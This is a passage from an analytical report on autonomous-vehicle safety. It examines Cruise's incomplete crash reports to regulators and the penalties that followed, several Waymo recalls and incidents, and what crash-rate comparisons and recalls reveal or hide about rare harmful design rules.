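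GM, Cruise's parent company, pushed it to correct the record, and Bleich reviewed the reports and asked staff to add the car's second movement. A Cruise lawyer initially thought this unnecessary because the recall report would cover it. The updated report, filed in early November, stated that the car had tried to pull over, "pulling the individual forward, rather than remaining stationary".

### Whether Cruise meant to mislead

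Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead regulators. It blamed poor leadership, bad judgment, weak coordination and an "us versus them" attitude toward government. It argued mainly that Cruise was unlikely to have tried to hide the dragging from the DMV while giving the full video to NHTSA and showing it to city officials on the same day.

That is a good argument against a coordinated plan to conceal the video. It applies less to the written reports, because Cruise had to describe the crash in its own words and a poor internet connection could not explain an omission. Quinn Emanuel also heard only Cruise's side of the disputed meetings.

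Federal prosecutors charged Cruise with giving NHTSA a false written record "with the intent to impede, obstruct, or influence the investigation", according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California. Cruise admitted the charge in a deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors hold off on a case while the company meets certain conditions.

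The prosecutors' account of the NHTSA meeting is nevertheless close to Quinn Emanuel's. The prosecutors accepted that employees had tried to show the dragging and that technical problems had prevented it. The accounts differ over the omissions from the reports. Quinn Emanuel attributed these mainly to lawyers who left too much to a paralegal, while Cruise later accepted responsibility for an offense that requires intent.

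These positions don't quite contradict each other, though they are hard to reconcile. The charge covers an intent to "influence" an investigation, which may not require a plan to hide the dragging permanently. The prosecutors' announcement also doesn't identify who had that intent. Cruise made the admission as part of a bargain, so it is weaker evidence than a trial verdict. It is still stronger evidence than Quinn Emanuel's finding, because Cruise made it against its own interest and after the firm had finished its report.

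Luu is more forgiving, arguing that the conduct Quinn Emanuel condemned is normal in the technology industry and that Cruise was probably more open than most major companies. He sees a clash between that industry's habits and those of safety-critical engineering, which plausibly explains why so many people at Cruise thought a video was enough. But Cruise was running cars on public streets under permits, and NHTSA's instructions specified what to include in a crash report.

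### The penalties and the end of Cruise's robotaxis

The official actions against Cruise over the crash and its disclosures were:

| Date | Body | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| October 24, 2023 | California DMV | Suspended Cruise's driverless permits |
| June 2024 | CPUC | Approved a settlement with a $112,500 penalty |
| September 30, 2024 | NHTSA | Announced a consent order with a $1.5 million civil penalty |
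| November 2024 | U.S. Attorney's Office | Announced a deferred prosecution agreement with a $500,000 criminal fine |

The DMV said it suspended Cruise's permits because the car's behavior raised doubts about whether Cruise's vehicles could respond safely to incidents involving pedestrians, and because Cruise had failed to disclose the pullover. To get the permits back, Cruise had to provide a root-cause analysis of the crash, show that it had tested any changes, and explain why it had not initially shared complete data. It could continue testing in California with safety drivers.

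The CPUC ordered Cruise in December 2023 to explain why it should not face sanctions. It accused the company of withholding information for 15 days and of misleading the public in a blog post that said it had "proactively shared information" with regulators. In January 2024, Cruise offered to pay $75,000 and promised better data reporting. The commission's final penalty was $112,500.

NHTSA's consent order covered more than this crash. The agency announced that the order addressed several incomplete reports, two of which had omitted the dragging. Cruise reviewed its earlier filings and amended four to add details about what its software had done, according to the order. The Products Liability Law Reporter notes that Cruise also had to submit a corrective action plan. Transport Topics' *Cruise Penalized Over Incomplete Reports on Robotaxi Crash* adds that the company had to report regularly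 on its operations and meet NHTSA every quarter.

The three-year criminal agreement requires Cruise to set up a safety compliance program, report on it annually and cooperate with government investigations. Prosecutors credited the company with investigating itself thoroughly, publishing the results and no longer employing the people it had identified as responsible. If Cruise breaks the agreement, prosecutors can revive the charge.

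The three financial penalties total about $2.1 million. The injured woman's settlement was apparently much larger, at least $8 million according to an unnamed person cited in Claims Journal's *GM Self-Driving Unit Cruise Admits to Submitting False Report, Will Pay Fine* (2024). The suspension probably cost Cruise more than any of the fines, since it stopped the company's driverless business in California and put its expansion there on hold. Days after the suspension, Cruise paused driverless operations everywhere, and in December 2023 it announced it was cutting 24 percent of its workforce.

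GM announced in December 2024 that it would stop funding Cruise's robotaxi business, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand the service. The crash and its aftermath had set Cruise back badly, but GM's stated reasons do not show how much that setback contributed to the decision.

### Why the omission was a safety problem

In its first report, Cruise said that the human driver of a Nissan had hit a pedestrian and thrown her in front of a robotaxi, which braked but could not stop in time. A regulator who read only that report might have seen a problem with the Nissan's driver, and perhaps with how quickly the robotaxi braked, but would have had no reason to suspect that Cruise's cars could start driving with a person underneath them.

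The car's second movement changed how NHTSA saw the crash. An agency official told Cruise in an October 13 call that the video had worried many of her colleagues because the car "didn't stay stopped". NHTSA opened its investigation three days later, and Cruise filed the recall in early November. Without the video, the agency would have had much less reason to look for the defect that the recall corrected.

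The DMV had to decide even sooner whether to let Cruise expand its fleet in San Francisco. Its director was already due at Cruise's offices on October 3 to discuss the expansion, and Cruise was still pursuing it two weeks later. The department could have allowed more cars onto the streets without knowing that their software had a dangerous flaw. In its suspension order, it wrote that Cruise's omission hindered its ability to evaluate the cars and put the public at risk.

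Full disclosure might not have taken the cars off the road immediately. NHTSA had the video by the afternoon of October 3 and took 13 days to open an investigation. The DMV suspended Cruise's permits 11 days after it received the full video. If it had received the video on October 3 and taken the same 11 days, the suspension would have come about ten days sooner. The chance of another serious collision in those ten days was roughly 0.5 to 5 percent, based on the mileage assumed earlier and Cruise's own estimate of how rare the flaw was.

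Accurate reports matter most for rare flaws like this one. If a defect causes one serious collision in tens of millions of miles, a regulator may see only one or two examples before someone dies, so an incomplete report can hide the only example.

### How the reporting rules have changed

Since June 2025, NHTSA's amended Standing General Order has given companies five days instead of one to report the most serious crashes. The extra time might help the person writing the report get the facts. But Cruise's ten-day report was just as incomplete as its first, so a short deadline was not the company's main problem.

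In 2023, California required a fuller account of a collision from companies testing their cars than from those running commercial robotaxi services. The state's collision form, which required a narrative of what had happened, applied only to vehicles operating under a testing permit. The Cruise car was operating under a deployment permit, so the company filed only a form about insurance.

Since July 2026, a California law has allowed police to issue a notice of noncompliance to the manufacturer when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. This gives the state a source of information other than the company. The law might not have helped in this case, because emergency crews reached the woman only after the car had made its final stop.

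Federal requirements have changed less for a company in Uber's position before the Tempe crash. According to the NTSB's summary of its investigations, there is still no federal requirement to manage safety risks when testing automated vehicles on public roads. Some states have introduced their own requirements, but the NTSB writes that many others have none.

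## Whether later robotaxi incidents show the same pattern

Two crashes are too few to show whether harmful rules are a common problem in automated driving or were specific to Tempe and San Francisco. If they are common, official documents should describe other cars that detected a hazard and then followed an instruction that made things worse. If not, later incidents should mostly result from perception errors or other people's behavior.

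The cases below all involve Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company and the largest in the United States. For each one, an official document at least partly explains what the software did and why, or contains questions about what it was designed to do. The cases of the towed truck and the Santa Monica child could be counterexamples to the pattern, because a wrong prediction seems to explain the first and a child's sudden movement the second.

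| Date | What happened | Remedy | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 11, 2023 | Two Waymo cars in Phoenix, minutes apart, hit the same pickup behind a tow truck | New software for 444 vehicles | Recall complete |
| May 21, 2024 | An empty car hit a utility pole in a Phoenix alley | New software and a new map for 672 vehicles | Recall complete |
| From September 2025 | Cars passed stopped school buses, mainly in Austin and Atlanta | New software for 3,067 vehicles | NHTSA is reviewing whether the fix worked; NTSB findings are preliminary |
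| January 23, 2026 | An empty car hit a nine-year-old girl near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries | None in the preliminary reports | NTSB and NHTSA findings are preliminary |
| April 20, 2026 | An empty car drove into a flooded stretch of road | Limits on where and when 3,791 vehicles may drive | Recall filed, with the final fix still in development |

Waymo wrote the recall reports itself, so a completed recall means only that the company reported a defect and says it has fixed it. The NTSB's investigations are independent but slow. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reported that the school-bus case would likely take 12 to 14 months from January 2026.

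### Moving out of a school bus's way

In September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for a school bus that was letting children off. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car then drove around the front of the bus, close to the children, and down the other side past the extended stop arm.

Waymo explained this kind of behavior in its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars had identified the buses and were stopping or had stopped. But Waymo had also designed them to avoid impeding "priority vehicles", which include school buses, so a waiting car moved if its software determined that the car might be in the bus's way. This feature had caused no such trouble until an August 2025 software release changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. After that, the software sometimes incorrectly determined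 that the car was blocking a priority vehicle.

The prediction error made the car move only because its software gave clearing the way priority over staying stopped for a bus with its stop arm out. Waymo's fix reversed that priority. The failure closely resembles the San Francisco crash, in which a stopped car also moved again because its software misinterpreted the situation and followed a rule meant to keep the car out of other people's way. Waymo was luckier, as it knew of 12 citations and no collisions.

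The fix reached every affected car by November 17, 2025. A year later, NHTSA opened a review of the fix because most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after that date. Waymo's cars still passed buses after the company changed the priority it had blamed, which complicates the explanation in the recall.

The fix may still have helped, because the faulty release had been in wide use for only about two months, whereas NHTSA could count later incidents over a much longer period. Waymo said it had received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Even if the fix helped, the original rule probably wasn't the only cause.

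An incident in Austin on January 12, 2026, points to another one. In NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It then sent its remote assistance staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. (Five other vehicles passed the same bus.)

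The remote agent made the mistake, but Waymo had designed the car so that one wrong answer could let it drive on. Koopman's proposal that a Cruise car wait for remote assistance after a collision would have carried the same risk. A stricter rule would keep the car stopped while its own sensors detected flashing lights or a stop arm, whatever the agent said. That might not have been enough in Austin, because the car's request to the agent suggests that its software had not clearly identified those signals.

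A month before the Austin incident, NHTSA told Waymo in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) to describe the criteria by which the software or remote staff could decide to pass a stopped bus.

### The pole and the flooded road

The car in the Phoenix alley was pulling over at low speed when it hit the pole. Waymo listed four conditions for such a collision in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024):

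- The pole stood within the road, and the map showed no hard edge between it and the drivable surface.
- The perception system gave the pole a "low damage score".
- The pole was in the car's intended path, for example during a pullover.
- Nothing else near the pole would have made the car steer clear.

Waymo didn't define the damage score, but it presumably estimates how much harm hitting an object would do, much like *D* in the braking calculation for Uber's car. Waymo's software had apparently detected a utility pole and estimated the harm from hitting it at close to zero.

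The low score was a perception error, letting it cancel the car's usual avoidance was a design choice, and the missing edge was a map error. Exponent found roughly the same mix of causes in San Francisco, also during a pullover. In *The Waymo Utility Pole Crash* (2024), Koopman suspects that the car could have driven down the middle of the alley without trouble and that the pullover exposed the flaw. He also asks how such a score for utility poles got through Waymo's reviews, simulations and road tests.

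Of the five incidents, the flooded road is the clearest case of a harmful rule. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) says the car was on a road with a 40 mph limit when it detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going. Waymo described a general defect in which its cars, on faster roads, "may slow but not stop" for a lane that might be impassable.

Waymo gave no reason for this behavior, but stopping for every large puddle on a fast road would probably cause rear-end collisions. Slowing down while the software checks a hazard is a sensible compromise, and Uber could have used it in Tempe. It works only if the car stops when the check does not rule out danger.

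The car had already detected the water, so better detection would have changed little. Waymo's immediate remedy was to keep its cars out of places and weather where they were likely to encounter flooded high-speed roads.

### Prediction errors and other people

The harmful-rule explanation fits the towed-truck incident poorly. A tow truck was pulling a pickup backward and at an angle, so part of the pickup stuck out into the next lane. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), Waymo wrote that its software may have incorrectly predicted the pickup's motion, but named no rule or priority that made the error worse. In Tempe, human-written rules produced the bad forecasts. Something similar may have happened here, but Waymo did not report this.

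The second Waymo car hit the pickup several minutes after the first. The contacts were minor, but they show how a fleet differs from a group of human drivers. Every car runs the same software, so if one car mishandles a situation, the next is likely to mishandle it too, whether the flaw is in a rule or in a prediction.

A perception failure also seems to explain a July 2026 recall by Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company. Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride* reports that after one Zoox vehicle drove into an active emergency, the company recalled over a hundred vehicles because they failed to identify smoke.

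Some filings don't separate perception failures from design failures. Waymo cars had 16 collisions with gates, chains and similar barriers, without injuries. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), Waymo attributed these to how the cars had detected the object "or how the Waymo ADS responded to the detection". That wording covers both causes, so the recall isn't evidence for one over the other.

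Tesla's record is hard to use for a different reason: crash counts don't show what the software was designed to do. Engadget reports that Tesla's robotaxis had more accidents than human drivers during their rollout in Austin. Los Angeles Times' *Self-driving Tesla hits and kills 71-year-old pedestrian on California freeway* (2026) describes a death more like the Tempe crash, because a driver was at the wheel and told police that the car had been driving itself. The highway patrol's early review of the video found that the car braked and swerved before impact, but it is unclear whether the driver or the software did this.

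### The child in Santa Monica

The obvious explanation for the Santa Monica collision is that a child moved suddenly. The girl got out of one of five cars waiting in line at a stop sign and crossed quickly between it and the SUV ahead, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). Santa Monica Daily Press' *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo student collision* reports that police said she entered the road outside the crosswalk and away from the crossing guard.

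Waymo says its car detected her as soon as she began to emerge and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. According to the company's model, an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) quotes both claims. If they are right, the car's perception worked and its emergency braking did far better than Uber's.

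The remaining question is how fast the car should have been going. It had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school. The speed limit at the point of impact was 25 mph, but a 15 mph zone ended about 40 feet earlier, a distance the car would cover in 1.6 seconds at 17 mph.

Driving two miles per hour slower past the line of cars outside the school could plausibly have prevented the collision. If a car brakes equally hard over the same distance, the square of its speed falls by the same amount. By Waymo's figures, the car slowed from 17 mph to 6 mph before impact, so the square of its speed fell by 17² − 6² = 253. At 15 mph, the square of its speed would have been only 225, so the car would have stopped just short of the girl. This assumes that the car would have started to brake at the same spot, and it relies on Waymo's account of the speeds.

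Riggs, who directs a University of San Francisco program on autonomous vehicles, says in KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* that Waymo's cars keep to the speed limit in school zones, unlike many people, and that a faster car would have hurt the girl more. Riggs is right, but the limit is a maximum, and Waymo could have chosen a lower speed near schools when children are arriving or leaving.

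NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) also treats the collision as a design question. The agency is asking whether the car showed "appropriate caution" and what its "intended behavior" near schools was. It says the girl ran from behind a double-parked SUV, whereas the NTSB, which had video, describes a line of cars at a stop sign. If the NTSB is right, it was fairly foreseeable that a child would get out of one of those cars.

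The response to the impact was close to what Koopman wanted from Cruise. The car stopped almost immediately and stayed in its lane. The girl walked to the curb, a remote agent called 911, and the car moved to the side later, when the agent gave it directions.

### Deaths involving robotaxis

Waymo vehicles had been involved in three fatal collisions by about the end of August 2026, according to Westword's *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault*. In two, human drivers hit empty Waymo cars from behind. In the third, a human driver reportedly hit a jaywalking pedestrian, whose body was thrown into the side of an empty Waymo.

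None of these deaths supports the idea that harmful rules are killing people, but the pedestrian's death weakens the claim that the San Francisco crash was too unusual to plan for. The Machine Record's *A car that had struck a pedestrian on Venice Boulevard*, which draws on Waymo's report to NHTSA, describes a similar event in Los Angeles in July 2026. A car seriously injured a pedestrian, then crossed into the opposite lane and hit a Waymo carrying riders. The crashes differed in their details, but human drivers have now hit a pedestrian right beside a robotaxi at least three times.

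### How often robotaxis crash

The best independent comparison with human drivers is *Rise of the machines*, a July 2026 study by the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). Robotaxi companies must report minor crashes that ordinary drivers usually don't. The study therefore examined reports of 736 crashes involving automated vehicles and judged that a reasonable person would have reported only 22 percent of them to the police.

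Waymo's driverless cars were involved in 64 of those crashes over about 50 million miles. According to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026), this works out to 1.28 per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas and years. Carrier Management (2026) gives the results by city and outcome:

| Comparison | Waymo's rate relative to human drivers |
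|---|---|
| All police-reportable crashes | 68% lower |
| Crashes with an injury | 81% lower |
| Single-vehicle crashes | 85% lower |
| Phoenix | 76% lower |
| Los Angeles | 71% lower |
| San Francisco | 35% lower |
| Austin (small sample) | 4% higher |

The overall difference is too large to be luck. Allowing for random variation, Waymo's 64 crashes are consistent with an underlying rate of about 1.0 to 1.6 crashes per million miles, which is 60 to 76 percent below the human rate.

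The comparison has other weaknesses. Waymo supplied its own mileage, and no other company had to disclose comparable figures, so the result can't be extended to Zoox or Tesla. It also relies on crash descriptions written by the companies, which can omit important facts. Cruise's first reports, for example, didn't mention that its car had dragged the pedestrian.

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes that Waymo didn't run driverless cars on freeways during the study period. It adds that empty cars lower the injury rate, because nobody is inside to get hurt. The Waymo was empty in 31 of the 64 crashes, according to AutoGuide's *Waymo Robotaxis Crash 68% Less Than Humans. Just Not in Texas*. The human average also includes people who were drunk, tired or looking at their phones, so a robotaxi can beat that average easily and still do worse than a careful driver in some situations.

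Waymo's own figures are more favorable. Engadget cites the company's claim of 94 percent fewer accidents with serious injuries. The IIHS result deserves more weight because it comes from people with no stake in Waymo, but both results favor the company.

### How a safe fleet can have a dangerous rule

A robotaxi fleet can have a low average crash rate over millions of ordinary miles and still follow a bad rule that applies only in a very rare situation. If such a flaw caused serious collisions as rarely as Cruise estimated for its collision software, it would be expected to cause 0.5 to 5 of them over the 50 million miles in the IIHS study.

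If Waymo's cars had the same flaw and it added five crashes to the 64, their rate would rise from 1.28 to 1.38 per million miles, still 66 percent below the human rate. Someone looking only at the total would not notice a rule that could make a car drag a person down the street.

Some harmful rules don't affect the crash rate. Waymo's cars passed school buses without hitting anyone, so these incidents don't count as crashes. They were still dangerous, because avoiding a collision depended on no child stepping out at the wrong moment, or on the car detecting the child and braking in time.

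When Waymo announced the recall, its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, cited twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers have, but also said that the company had to recognize "when our behavior should be better", according to Campus Safety's *Waymo Issues Recall After Self-Driving Cars Pass Stopped School Buses*. The low crash rate is a good reason to keep the cars on the road while engineers repair a rule, but the rule still needs to be repaired.

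### What recalls leave out

Design choices clearly contributed to three of the five cases (the buses, the pole and the flood) and may have contributed to the one in Santa Monica. Recalls are a biased sample, so these cases don't show that design choices cause most robotaxi crashes.

A company files a recall when it finds a defect in its own product, so a crash that another driver caused will rarely lead to one. Software defects are also easy to fix across a fleet, and the company often has a fix before it files, so the recall report describes the problem that the fix solved. Waymo said in *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) that it had updated its whole fleet a month before it recalled the software involved in the towed-truck crash. A vague weakness, such as poor perception in heavy rain, may improve gradually over many releases without a recall.

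The labels can also be misleading. NHTSA titled its acknowledgment of the pole recall *ADS Software Error May Cause Crash* (2024), but the remedy included both new software and a new map.

Crash data show a very different pattern. The IIHS study found that automated vehicles were unlikely to be the striking vehicle or the main contributor to a crash, and other drivers were the main factor in the fatal Waymo collisions. Rules like Cruise's pullover rule therefore seem to recur among the defects companies find in their own cars, but they account for few of those cars' crashes.
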